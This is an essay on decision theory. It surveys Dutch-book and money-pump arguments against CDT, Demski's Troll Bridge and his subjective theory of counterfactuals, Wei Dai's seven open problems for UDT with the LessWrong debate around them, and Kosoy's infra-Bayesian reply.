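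The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly, so buying is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Followers of EDT and FDT therefore buy neither box. A follower of CDT reasons that the contents are already fixed and that at least one box must contain money, since the seller can't have expected him to take both. He must therefore think that at least one of the boxes has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing money. By his calculation, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it.

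The buyer loses money only on average, and CDT and EDT disagree partly about what an average means. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an offer that guarantees a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

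This order also works against a buyer with foresight, who pays because he can predict what he will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a simpler scheme, in which the seller lets the buyer return the box for a fee, might fail because he would foresee the return and never buy.

They concede that a change of mind isn't always a fault. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would pay to commit to one box before the predictor examines her, but would take both boxes afterwards. She can explain the change, because she could still influence the prediction earlier. EDT has a similar inconsistency when both boxes are transparent. But the buyer can't explain a change of mind between Monday and Tuesday this way, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. On Monday he regards Tuesday's choice as something to predict, and on Tuesday he regards it as something he controls.

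The buyer would find it difficult to be unpredictable enough to stop the seller from profiting, because she can profit with any accuracy above 50% if she adjusts the prize. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that has reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the seller sees the buyer toss a coin to decide, she can empty both boxes.

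Causal decision theorists could also change their theory. If the buyer chose a policy on Monday and kept to it, he would not pay the 20 cents, because a policy of buying nothing is better than paying to cancel. That prevents the certain loss, but the buyer would still buy a box and lose money on average if the seller made only the Tuesday offer. Causal decision theorists could instead use several probability distributions and judge each act by the one that makes it look worst. The first box is probably empty under one distribution and the second is probably empty under another, so the buyer would buy neither. He could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more under every distribution. So the examples are strong evidence against orthodox CDT, as Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude, but they don't show that everyone must take one box. Demski's conclusion is more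 general but relies on more assumptions.

### Getting across Troll Bridge

If counterfactual and conditional expectations must agree, the easiest way to ensure this is to calculate only the conditional ones, as EDT does. Demski rejects this because of Troll Bridge, where such an agent refuses to cross because of a proof about its own code. In his 2021 payoffs, crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being on the bridge when the troll destroys it is worth −10. The proof begins by supposing that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 and crosses anyway. To have crossed, it must also have proved that crossing yields 10, or at least 0, so its proof system is inconsistent and the troll destroys the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that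 crossing yields −10, and it stays put.

An agent that thought its proof system was probably inconsistent would be wise not to cross. Demski is troubled that the proof stops the agent however confident it is that the system is consistent. It also seems that the agent could cross safely. Troll Bridge therefore differs from a puzzle where the troll punishes every experimental crossing, since an agent in that puzzle may be right to be afraid.

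Demski's solution is an agent that keeps its counterfactual expectations separate from its conditional ones, even though both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Under the supposition that begins the proof, the conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation need not fall. The agent can therefore cross because it expects 10, without having proved a contradiction. Its crossing no longer implies that its proof system is inconsistent, so the argument fails.

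There is then no proof that crossing yields −10, so the conditional expectation can remain at 10. The two expectations differ only under a supposition that turns out to be false. A bookie can't exploit this difference, because the expectations agree about everything the agent might really do.

The troll could instead destroy the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski thinks this would make the puzzle uninteresting. The troll would punish everyone who departs from EDT, and followers of EDT don't cross, so nobody could cross safely.

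A commenter proposed a more difficult troll. Any useful method X for working out counterfactuals must draw conclusions from suppositions, so X will resemble a logical system. This troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent. The agent can repeat the argument inside X and will again refuse to cross. The commenter concluded that separating counterfactuals from ordinary reasoning isn't enough, and that X must lack some rule of ordinary logic that nobody has identified.

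Demski agreed that his solution requires the rules for counterfactuals to be very weak. He conceded that an agent with the wrong starting beliefs might still refuse to cross. His proposal allows a rational agent to cross the bridge but does not show that refusing is irrational, and he said he had no proposal for showing that.

### Permissive and restrictive theories

Demski describes two ways to make counterfactuals subjective. In the one he calls permissive, almost any counterfactual beliefs are rational. The basic rule is that a counterfactual must be right about what actually happens. If an agent believes that doing B would lead to A, and it does B, then A must follow. The agent can test this belief by doing B. Demski allows further rules as long as they don't forbid taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

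He thinks this theory is plausible but wrong. Besides the Dutch book, he objects that it can stop an agent from learning from experience. In his example, an agent repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the small one. The agent considers two hypotheses. Under the physical hypothesis, the contents of the big box don't depend on the choice, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. Under the logical hypothesis, taking one box pays $10 and taking both pays $1. The table shows how expected payoffs vary with the agent's probability of taking one box.

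| Probability of taking one box | Physical: one box | Physical: both boxes | Logical: one box | Logical: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| 0.5 | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |

Suppose the agent starts out mainly believing the physical hypothesis, is unsure what it will do, and takes one box. It receives $10, exactly the figure the logical hypothesis gave in advance. The physical hypothesis also fits this result, because the agent now knows that the big box was full and believes that taking both boxes would have paid $11. In another round it takes both boxes, receives $1, and believes that taking one would have paid nothing. Both beliefs obey the permissive rule, because the rule covers only the act the agent actually performs. The agent may go on thinking that one-boxing costs it $1, even though it earns $10 whenever it takes one box and $1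 whenever it takes both.

Demski works this out using logical induction, in which an agent's beliefs are prices in an imaginary market and traders who bet well gain influence over those prices. In an ordinary conditional bet about taking both boxes, the traders get their money back if the agent takes only one. Traders who believe the logical hypothesis would then win on the acts the agent performs and lose nothing on the others. Under the permissive theory, a bet about taking both boxes stays open after the agent has taken one. Its price stays near $11, so traders who bet on $1 probably lose their money.

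Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief by suggesting that the agent might think the predictor rewards one-boxing done as an experiment but not one-boxing done for its own sake. Demski admitted that no agent could learn otherwise from experience in such a world, but he did not think this justified a rule that prevents learning in the ordinary case. He also had not proved that the physical hypothesis survives. When a reader argued that its supporters in the market might lose money, Demski said he had tried to show that they would, had failed, and would be pleased if the reader was right.

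His preferred theory, which he calls restrictive, adds enough rules to make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent learns. They need not always be equal, and a proof about an act must not automatically change its counterfactual expectation, or the Troll Bridge problem would return. The agent would learn partly by experiment, because if its two expectations for an act differ, it has a reason to try the act and find out which is right. But a sensible agent won't press a button that may destroy the world, so the two expectations might never converge for acts it considers too dangerous.

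Demski suggests that researchers could build such a theory either by looking for further axioms or by basing counterfactuals on bets that are cancelled if the agent acts otherwise. The second approach would require abandoning the usual definition of conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Under that definition, a proof that B implies A makes P(A | B) equal one, and the Troll Bridge argument applies again. He later described a special kind of contract that such proofs would not affect until the agent had done B, and admitted that it "sounds like a huge hack". It would also probably need the chicken rule, which the permissive theory does not need.

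### What remained to be done

Demski said he had not constructed a working version of his theory. He listed many problems for readers to work on, including which axioms allow an agent to cross Troll Bridge and whether an agent using the restrictive theory learns to take one box. He also asked whether such an agent would choose to keep its decision rule, and suspected that an agent using the permissive theory would not keep its rule if it expected to meet predictors.

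Demski thought the theory might be useful in AI alignment. An agent working alone never sees the results of acts it doesn't take, but a human supervisor could occasionally correct a counterfactual expectation that looks badly wrong.

Even if the mathematics works out, the theory covers only part of the subject. Demski divides decision theory into counterfactuals, logical updatelessness and problems involving several agents interacting. He puts Newcomb's problem, five-and-ten, Troll Bridge and Death in Damascus under counterfactuals. None of his proposals deals with the problems under logical updatelessness, which include the counterfactual mugging, the termite letter, Parfit's hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Parfit's hitchhiker is one of the three problems Yudkowsky and Soares used to introduce FDT, so "mostly settled" doesn't apply to all of their main examples.

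A reader doubted that only formal work was left. He thought researchers might eventually replace the boundary between an agent and its world with another concept, and that counterfactuals might also turn out to be approximations. Demski called this position sensible. He hoped that good results about learning would rule out many paradoxes at once and leave less reason to worry about such questions.

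### Two other subjective views

Jessica Taylor holds a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism. Demski says it resembles his own claim that counterfactuals are subjective, but that she seems to combine it with what he calls the inferential theory. Under that theory, an agent should reason about an act exactly as it would about new information, by adding "I do this" to what it knows and seeing what follows. Demski considers this the main intuition behind EDT, but thinks it is probably wrong because it leads to the Troll Bridge proof. He was surprised that Taylor saw the two ideas as so close, though he also wanted to combine them. He would keep the inferential theory's figures for acts the agent might really take, but calculate them differently.

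Chris Leong argued that counterfactuals are things people construct. He compared them to the ship of Theseus, whose owners have replaced every part. Whether it is still the same ship depends only on which definition is useful. Similarly, no fact of standard logic determines what would be true if 1 + 1 were 3. Leong thought researchers should ask which definitions are useful and for what. He favoured a definition that counts every complete state of the world that fits what an agent knows as a possibility. He had once claimed that every other kind of counterfactual gets its meaning from this one, but withdrew the claim.

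Leong also noticed a problem with programs that compare their own possible outputs when only one output is logically consistent. To judge that output the best, the program must also assign values to the inconsistent ones. Leong suggested treating an inconsistent situation as a data structure from which the program extracts a value. For example, if a list contains contradictory entries about a cat but only one entry about a mouse, which records it as alive, the program can read off that the mouse is alive. In standard logic, the contradiction about the cat would also prove that the mouse is dead. Leong admitted that he had no good explanation of why anyone should care which of these structures is best.

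In reply, Demski compared counterfactuals to probability. He described his position as "counterfactuals are subjective but have significant coherence constraints" and leaned toward requiring them to agree with the agent's evidence, but added "I don't claim to be unconfused". He called his theory boring because it leaves the interesting problems to other parts of decision theory. He also agreed with Leong that people invent counterfactuals, and compared them to utility functions, which describe real human preferences badly but help people think about what they would want on reflection.

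Demski had described his constraint as a version of the rule that supposing what one actually did should yield what actually happened. Leong asked what this meant, since he found one reading trivial and another circular. The repeated Newcomb example supports the charge of triviality, because an agent can obey the rule and still believe that two-boxing would have paid $11. The Dutch book adds a more demanding condition, but it may be circular. The argument for the condition is that an agent that broke it would lose money if a bookie made certain offers, which is itself a counterfactual. Demski can reply that Dutch book arguments for the axioms of probability also depend on imagining bets that never take place. If so, Dutch books can improve people's counterfactual reasoning but cannot justify it without already relying on counterfactuals.

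### How Demski's view changed

In October 2018, Demski was already arguing that a rational version of CDT would have to agree with EDT. He and Garrabrant listed logical counterfactuals as an open problem that same month. By January 2019 he had the first Dutch book, which he used to support *CDT=EDT=UDT*. He also asked, in *When is CDT Dutch Bookable*, under what conditions the argument worked. One person answered with a contest in which CDT agents must each estimate what the majority will do. They all make the estimate in much the same way, so they tend to bet alike and lose to the house.

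At this stage Demski tended to treat the argument as support for EDT. In the revised version, which he says represents his view in late 2019, he makes the weaker claim that the two expectations should agree, and he counts Troll Bridge as a strong reason to prefer a form of CDT that agrees with EDT. He wrote there that he wished he could call it his last word on CDT and EDT. By April 2021 he had persuaded Eisenstat, who had for some time favoured something like the permissive theory.

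Demski came to regard the problem as nearly solved rather than open, mainly because he changed his mind about what a solution has to provide. He no longer expected a procedure for determining what a predictor would have done if a fixed program had returned something else. When a reader expressed excitement at the word "settled", he replied that he should have phrased the claim more modestly.

Another reader later asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics and whether Demski still found the approach promising. A third believed he had a simple theory under which an agent crosses Troll Bridge and avoids the Dutch book, but he had not fully formalized it and could not yet say how the agent would learn. In January 2026, a comment linked to the post under Zvi Mowshowitz's article on Claude's constitution, in which he calls FDT correct.

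## Wei Dai's seven open problems of 2023

Wei Dai looked back on fourteen years of work on UDT in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai 2023), a LessWrong post of 13 September 2023. He thought MIRI had perhaps "mispositioned" FDT, which he regards as MIRI's variant of UDT, by presenting it as a clear advance in decision theory. He suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented the same work as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized. In his view, philosophers used to have one major open problem, Newcomb's problem or the choice between EDT and CDT, and now had many. He was "really not sure" whether UDT was on the right track.

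In a follow-up comment, Dai said his criticism of MIRI was probably unfair. MIRI had sent him drafts to review, and he didn't think he had objected to how they presented the theory. He also recalled that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems together, including Newcomb's problem, the counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a psychological twin, and the puzzles about observers and copies that had first led him to the idea. Nobody knew then that the remaining problems would stay open so long.

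Dai's guess about philosophers is partly plausible. Schwarz and MacAskill might have objected less to FDT's missing account of counterfactuals if the paper had presented the gap as a discovery. But they also rejected some of FDT's verdicts, and more modest claims would not have changed their minds about those.

Dai listed seven problems:

1. *Indexical values.* Humans seem to care especially about themselves, but an agent with such values would want to change them.
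2. *Commitment races and logical updatelessness.* Agents may rush to bind themselves before they have thought things through, and it is unclear how an agent could ignore mathematical facts it has learned.
3. *Anthropic reasoning.* UDT turns some questions about probability into questions about preference, which may be a mistake.
4. *2TDT-1CDT.* In a population made up mostly of TDT or UDT agents, a few CDT agents do better than the rest.
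5. *Game theory.* Games between UDT agents are more confusing than anything CDT agents have to deal with.
6. *Source code.* A UDT agent has access to its own program, and humans do not.
7. *Logical conditionals and counterfactuals.* It is unclear how to define them, or whether the definitions lead to reasonable decisions.

These seven were the major problems Wei Dai had been trying to solve, or hoping others would solve, before he mostly left decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. He warned that the list might be incomplete. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of them, and most were "wide open". Only the last is directly about counterfactuals.

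### Selfish values and copies

Words such as "I" and "here" are indexical, which means their reference depends on who uses them and where. Preferences can be indexical too. If two copies of a person each think "I want the money", they have the same thought but want different copies to get it.

Dai had explained the difficulty in *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post he had written by 2012. In an example from the comments, a machine is about to copy a selfish woman. One of the two copies will then choose between

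- A: 1 unit of pleasure for herself
- B: 2 units of pleasure for the other copy

Before the copying, the woman regards both copies as her future self. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up as either one, A is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to her and B is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so she hopes the copy who gets the choice will choose B. But that copy is selfish too, and by then she knows which copy she is, so she chooses A. The woman would therefore like to make herself less selfish before the machine starts. Dai calls values like hers reflectively inconsistent, because an agent that has them would want to replace them.

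A UDT agent avoids this problem because it can't have indexical values. Its utility function assigns a value to a complete history of the world, which includes what happens to each copy but not which copy is "me". The agent may value one copy more than another, but that preference must be fixed from the start and can't change when the agent learns which copy it is. Dai puts "solves" in quotation marks because humans do seem to have indexical values and the theory leaves them out.

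In the earlier post, he considers three ways to design a selfish agent:

- An agent could value its own perceptions. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is of this type.
- An agent could have fixed preferences about the world that include a detailed description of itself as the individual to care about.
- An agent could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

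Agents that value their own perceptions and agents whose preferences change with their observations both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, so they would want to modify themselves in advance if they could. An agent with a fixed description of itself wouldn't want to, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

One commenter replied that a brain doesn't need a description of its owner, because it can point to her. Similarly, a computer can store the position of some data in a file, and that position will refer to different data on a different computer. This may explain how a newborn could be selfish, but it doesn't solve the problem of copying. If a machine duplicates the woman's brain, the same pointer refers to a different person in each copy, which is why the copy with the choice prefers A.

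People also have more options than the agents in Dai's examples. An AI whose preferences change with its observations would freeze its current ones. A human might instead decide that the earlier changes were mistakes and return to the values she had before them. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai did not know which option a person should choose. He concluded that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

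A reader of Dai's 2023 post suggested that agents give priority to the original, so an agent that couldn't tell whether it was the original or a copy would act in the original's interests. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, such an agent could pay the $100, because it might be the simulation and the payment might earn the original $10,000. Someone else doubted that there is always a well-defined original. The reader answered that the agent could then serve whichever successor the original would have named. To do that, the agent has to know what the original would have wanted in a situation the original may never have imagined.

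Another commenter asked whether unselfish values are any better for an agent that updates on what it observes. They aren't, at least in the counterfactual mugging. An updating agent that plays only on behalf of a charity is still reflectively inconsistent, because before the toss it would want to commit to paying Omega, but after tails it will refuse to pay.

Dai later discussed this point in LessWrong comments with Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who rejects UDT. DiGiovanni said that he cares only about the real world, not worlds that might have existed. He thought the usual reason for acting otherwise was that a rational person's choices at different times should be consistent, and he saw no independent argument for that requirement. Dai replied that someone with this view should be puzzled that he sometimes wants to restrict his own later choices, since his later self will know more about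 which world is real.

DiGiovanni answered that in Parfit's hitchhiker, the man in the desert and the man at the cash machine have different incentives, and neither is making a mistake. That answer is coherent, and a better account of counterfactuals seems unlikely to refute it, because Dai and DiGiovanni agree about what paying achieves at each stage. They disagree about whether the conflict between the two selves is a sign of irrationality.

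### Anthropic reasoning as preference

Anthropic reasoning deals with evidence about which observer one is, or about the fact that one exists. The best-known example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Some philosophers say one half, because she always knew that she would wake and has learned nothing new. Others say one third, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

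According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a UDT agent in the Sleeping Beauty problem can act as if there were no fact about whether today is Monday or Tuesday. Until it learns the day, it regards itself as all of its copies at once. It chooses one policy for every awakening and scores that policy using the coin's original probability of one half.

The dispute then comes back in another form. Suppose that one copy of an agent wakes if the coin lands heads, and two copies wake in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each copy can pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. A copy that buys the ticket gains 60 cents after heads and loses 40 cents after tails. The value of a policy of buying depends on how the agent combines its copies' results:

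- if it adds up the money of all its copies: 0.5 × $0.60 + 0.5 × 2 × (−$0.40) = −$0.10
- if it takes the average per copy: 0.5 × $0.60 + 0.5 × (−$0.40) = $0.10

An agent that cares about the total does not buy the ticket, and would do so only if the price were below 33⅓ cents. It bets as if the probability of heads were one third. An agent that cares about the average would buy at any price below 50 cents, as if the probability were one half. Both agents started with the same beliefs about the coin and have not revised them, and they differ only in what they want for their copies.

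Dai asks whether it is right to treat anthropic reasoning as a matter of preference about one's copies and, if so, where those preferences should come from. When a reader asked for the main reasons to think it is wrong, Dai said he knew of no good ones. But he didn't think this approach solved the problem, because someone would still have to show either which preferences are correct or that none are. He suspected that UDT might even make the problem harder, because it turns a problem about probability into one about ethics, and people don't have a great record of solving ethical problems.

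One commenter thought the problem had little to do with UDT, since people had made betting arguments about Sleeping Beauty without it and had failed to convince each other. The commenter also didn't find it philosophically troubling that there is no law about how to value copies. Someone who regards the choice between totals and averages as a matter of taste has nothing left to explain. Dai isn't sure that it is a matter of taste, and a theory of counterfactuals wouldn't settle the question, because everyone agrees on what would happen if the copies bought tickets.

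### 2TDT-1CDT

An important argument for UDT is that CDT agents would want to become more like UDT agents if they could. Dai's fourth problem is a situation where a CDT agent has good reason to stay as it is.

The agents pair up at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. In this example, 90% of the agents follow UDT and 10% follow CDT. The agents all know these proportions, but none can tell which kind of agent it has been paired with.

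| | Against a UDT agent (90%) | Against a CDT agent (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT agent, cooperates | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| CDT agent, defects | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |

Each UDT agent treats its choice as one that all UDT agents will make. If they all defected, everyone would get 1, so they cooperate and average 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 2.8. In general, if a proportion p of the agents follow UDT, the UDT agents average 2p and the CDT agents average 2p + 1. The CDT agents are ahead by 1 whatever the proportion, but the UDT agents cooperate as long as they make up more than half of the agents.

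If a single CDT agent in this population became a UDT agent, its average payoff would fall from 2.8 to about 1.8. Even if every CDT agent switched, each would get only 2. A UDT agent can't gain by switching to CDT either because, as Dai points out, it would expect the other UDT agents to switch too, and then everyone would get 1. So both kinds of agent keep their decision rules, and the CDT agents remain better off.

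Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this comparison is unfair, as they say of the game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. By their reasoning, each agent should be judged in a population where 90% of the others share its theory. A UDT agent then averages 1.8 and a CDT agent gets 1. That is a reasonable way to rank the theories, but Dai asks whether a CDT agent in this particular population has a reason to change, and it doesn't.

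Several readers thought the result was not really about decision theory. One argued that if two groups enter such a tournament and each picks the strategy that is best for its own members on average, the smaller group will do better. This holds for the payoffs above. If the 10% were also UDT agents, with choices linked only to one another's, they would get 2 by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting, so they would defect. On this view, members of the larger group do worse because they care about a larger group.

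Dai answered that the situation is not symmetrical. A few UDT agents living among many CDT agents do no better than the majority. (With these payoffs, everyone defects and gets 1.) He also denied that UDT agents care about each other. In a one-shot game, one would attack another if doing so had no bad consequences for itself. The reader replied that perhaps the right decision theory should prevent this. An agent that has just woken up, and has not yet looked at the world or at its own utility function, could commit to cooperating with everyone who is ever in the same position. Such an agent would not kill a sleeping agent to steal five dollars. This commitment requires more of an agent than Dai's UDT does, since his agents know their utility functions when they choose a policy.

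Other readers thought that the CDT agents gain by being mistaken for something else. One compared them to a person who knows she can get away with cheating when everyone else thinks they can't. This reader argued that it is always an advantage if others think their choices are correlated with yours and you know they are not. In reply to a similar comment about agents that hide their code, Dai said, "Nobody is being tricked." The UDT agents know that a tenth of the population follows CDT and take this into account, so they still do worse even though their estimates are accurate.

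In another reply, a reader suggested that a UDT agent with slightly different source code from the rest might also defect. In that case, the CDT agents do well because they can choose differently from the majority, and following CDT is only one way to do that. Dai said that supporters of UDT generally hope small differences in code don't matter, because UDT agents are unlikely to all have identical code. If small differences did matter, the claim that UDT agents cooperate with each other would be false or of little practical use. The reader agreed that one might hope so, but was not sure it was true. A good theory of logical counterfactuals should determine how similar two programs have to be for their choices to be linked. It would not remove the CDT agents' advantage, since the calculation already assumes that the UDT agents' choices are perfectly linked.

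One commenter concluded that no decision rule is best in every world, because how well a rule works depends on which rules other agents follow. For example, in a world where a small lead could grow into control of everything, UDT agents might all defect to keep the CDT agents from getting ahead. This seems the most natural reading of Dai's puzzle. It weakens the case for UDT as the rule every agent would adopt on reflection, though it doesn't show that the UDT agents choose badly.

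The tournament is easier to analyse than most games between UDT agents because its description specifies which choices go together. Dai's fifth problem concerns games whose descriptions don't. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only her own. A UDT agent can't assume that the others will keep their strategies if it changes its own, since some of them may run similar programs and others may be predicting it. It has to work out how its policy is related to theirs while they do the same. An agent may also gain by making a firm demand before it has worked out what the others will do, but if two agents both hurry to do this, their demands may be incompatible. Dai includes these commitment races in the second problem, along with logical updatelessness.

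### Reasoning about correlation without source code

Even if researchers knew how the outputs of any two programs depend on each other, people might not be able to use that knowledge. A UDT agent has its source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so whether another agent's decision is correlated with its own is at least potentially a well-defined mathematical question. A human has no such description of herself, so she can't write down what Dai wants an agent to condition on, which is a statement of what a particular program returns.

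A commenter on Dai's post didn't see why FDT should require source code, since people reason about correlations between their own decisions and other people's all the time. They urge each other to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did, and not to throw away plastic bottles because everyone would be living among rubbish if everybody did. In the commenter's account, a person identifies others who reason as she does, imagines the world that would result from each conclusion they might all reach, and picks the conclusion that leads to the best world. The commenter argued that anyone who knows something about how she and other people came to think as they do can detect such correlations with some probability, and that reading a program's code is just a special case in which the evidence is unusually good.

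The commenter is right that certainty isn't necessary, but it is much harder to say how strong the correlation is. Suppose a voter believes 10,000 other people will reach the same conclusion as she does, for the same reasons. Under UDT, her decision is then worth 10,001 votes, which may well justify an hour in a queue. If she believes nobody else's choice depends on her reasoning, it is worth one vote. Thoughtful people could hold either belief, and knowing that other voters share her culture and education doesn't tell her which is closer to the truth.

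It is also unclear whether people who ask "what if everybody did that?" are thinking about correlation. Someone who refuses to drop a bottle seldom believes that thousands of strangers will drop theirs if she does. She may just think it is wrong to take advantage of other people's restraint, which the commenter grants moral philosophers would call a form of rule utilitarianism. The examples show that people find the conclusions of such reasoning attractive, but they are weak evidence that people can estimate the correlations.

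The sixth problem is partly about counterfactuals. With a solution for computer programs, a human would at least know what she is trying to estimate, but she would still need a way to apply it to a brain she can't inspect.

### Conditionals or counterfactuals

In the seventh problem, Dai asks how to define logical conditionals, which correspond to conditioning on an output, and logical counterfactuals, which correspond to setting the output in a graph. He had preferred conditioning, but in the list he doesn't assume it is correct. Even a precise definition can lead to bad decisions, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

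Conditioning can also go wrong, even in a simple game. Suppose that an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, against a program that resembles its own but isn't identical. Before it has analysed the other program, it thinks there is a 40% chance that both will cooperate, a 40% chance that both will defect, and a 10% chance of each of the two mismatches. Conditional on its own cooperation, the other program cooperates with probability 0.8, and conditional on its own defection, with probability 0.2. The agent calculates

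- cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- defect: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

It therefore prefers to cooperate. But suppose it first spends an hour analysing the other program and works out what that program will return. If the other program cooperates, the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the other program defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So the agent will defect whatever it discovers. If the other program reasons the same way, both defect and get 1 each, and both would have done better if they had thought less.

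Every conditional probability in this example is well defined, but the agent still needs to know how much of its own reasoning to take into account when it conditions. This is a question about logical updatelessness. An agent that uses counterfactuals faces the same question, because someone must decide whether its graph should still contain an arrow to the other program's choice after the agent has calculated that choice.

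A solution to the seventh problem, a full account of what depends on an agent's output, would probably help with the games in the fifth problem and the human correlations in the sixth, and it might clarify the second. It would not settle whether to keep selfish values or how to weigh the interests of copies, and a CDT agent in a population of cooperators would still have no reason to change.

Dai didn't discuss Demski's 2021 claim that counterfactuals were "mostly settled". But a researcher who had spent several months with Demski trying to formalize logical updatelessness replied that they had run into some of the problems on Dai's list, including commitment races and the question of logical conditionals versus counterfactuals.

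### Reactions and Dai's later views

One commenter still called UDT a clear advancement despite its open problems, writing that it raises many puzzles but that its basic intuition is more satisfying than CDT or EDT, even if it is difficult to formalize completely. Another doubted that any single decision theory could be optimal for every agent in every universe, and took the length of the debate as evidence that none is. Vanessa Kosoy disputed Dai's description of the problems as "wide open", arguing that her own research had made progress on them, but Dai kept his description.

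A later reviewer of the post had not made much of it at first. The reviewer then tried to apply the theory to particular problems, mostly about bargains between agents that can't communicate and must reason about what the others would do, and found it as confusing as Dai had said. The reviewer came to regard Dai's thesis as true, insightful and pretty important, but did not know whether the post's specific examples had aged well.

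Dai became more explicit about his doubts in a comment that seems to date from autumn 2024: "I actually no longer fully endorse UDT". He still thought it better than any other specific approach he knew, but it had a number of open problems, and he thought someone might eventually find something better. DiGiovanni had asked why Dai expected his future self to follow UDT when it no longer served his interests. Dai answered that if he followed it, it would be because he thought it was right at the time, not because of a past commitment. This defence differs from the one in *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment*, which relies on a promise made in advance.

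Dai did not accept every criticism of the theory. One critic argued that a UDT agent with a broad range of starting beliefs would probably never learn, because it would give some weight to imaginary gods and obey their arbitrary commands. Dai answered that ordinary Bayesian agents can have the same problem. A Bayesian who starts out convinced that a god will reward her after death for not eating apples may avoid apples all her life. He thought reasonable starting beliefs would solve the problem in both cases, but he was not sure that such beliefs are merely subjective. He thought philosophers still had to work out what they are and what they should contain.

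In November 2025, Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai 2025), a list of AI risk problems that he had tried to make easier for others to understand. The list places decision theory under philosophical problems, with probability theory and metaethics. It places UDT separately, under problems with specific ideas, with utilitarianism and several proposals for making AI safe. When someone asked in the discussion whether anyone outside MIRI's circle had made progress on the problems he had raised, Dai said that not much came to mind. He said people around the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, had done a good deal of work on decision theory, but mostly after he had moved on to other subjects, so he was not sure how much of it was progress.

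## Vanessa Kosoy's reply that the updateless idea still stands

In September 2023, Vanessa Kosoy disputed Dai's pessimism in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. She argued that all seven of his problems came down to two unfinished parts of her own research: a difficulty in her theory of agents as physical parts of the world, and a theory of how her agents bargain. Dai asked whether she meant to include selfish values, anthropic reasoning, the mixed population and source code. She sketched an answer for each, and later conceded that it was fair to call the problems open.

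Kosoy took Dai to be saying that nobody had made progress on these problems, so UDT might have been "the wrong turn entirely". Dai said this was basically right, though a bit stronger than he would put it. Kosoy thought researchers had since learned a lot about agents, and that this supported UDT. In her view, none of the old attempts to formalize UDT is correct, but the theory is "morally" correct because its intuition and its recommendations in many specific cases are largely justified. She was more confident in UDT than Dai was, but unlike Zvi Mowshowitz, who claims that FDT is correct, she did not claim that an existing theory is correct.

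The progress she had in mind came from infra-Bayesianism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced it as a way to deal with environments that the agent can't fully describe or that can simulate the agent's future choices. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over how the world might be, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions and treats none of them as more likely than another. It chooses the policy with the best expected result under whichever distribution is worst for that policy.

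Other agents are an example of something an agent can't fully describe. If Alice and Bob are equally complex, Alice generally can't store a complete model of Bob. A Bayesian Alice may then give zero probability to what Bob actually does, and no evidence can correct that. An infra-Bayesian Alice can believe, for example, that Bob cooperates in every even-numbered round and leave the rest of his behavior open.

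### Starting with the most hopeful hypothesis

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* gives the fullest account of Kosoy's bargaining proposal. A scholar at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, expanded it from a draft of hers, and it had appeared by May 2024. Each agent has a list of hypotheses about how the others behave. The value of a hypothesis is the payoff the agent can be sure of if the hypothesis is true. The agent then

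1. finds the hypotheses that fit everything it has seen so far
2. keeps those with the highest value
3. picks one of these at random, weighted by its prior
4. follows the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation contradicts it, then returns to step 1.

The list always includes the hypothesis that anything may happen. No observation can contradict it, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. The agent tries the most optimistic hypotheses first, but it assumes the worst about whatever each one leaves open.

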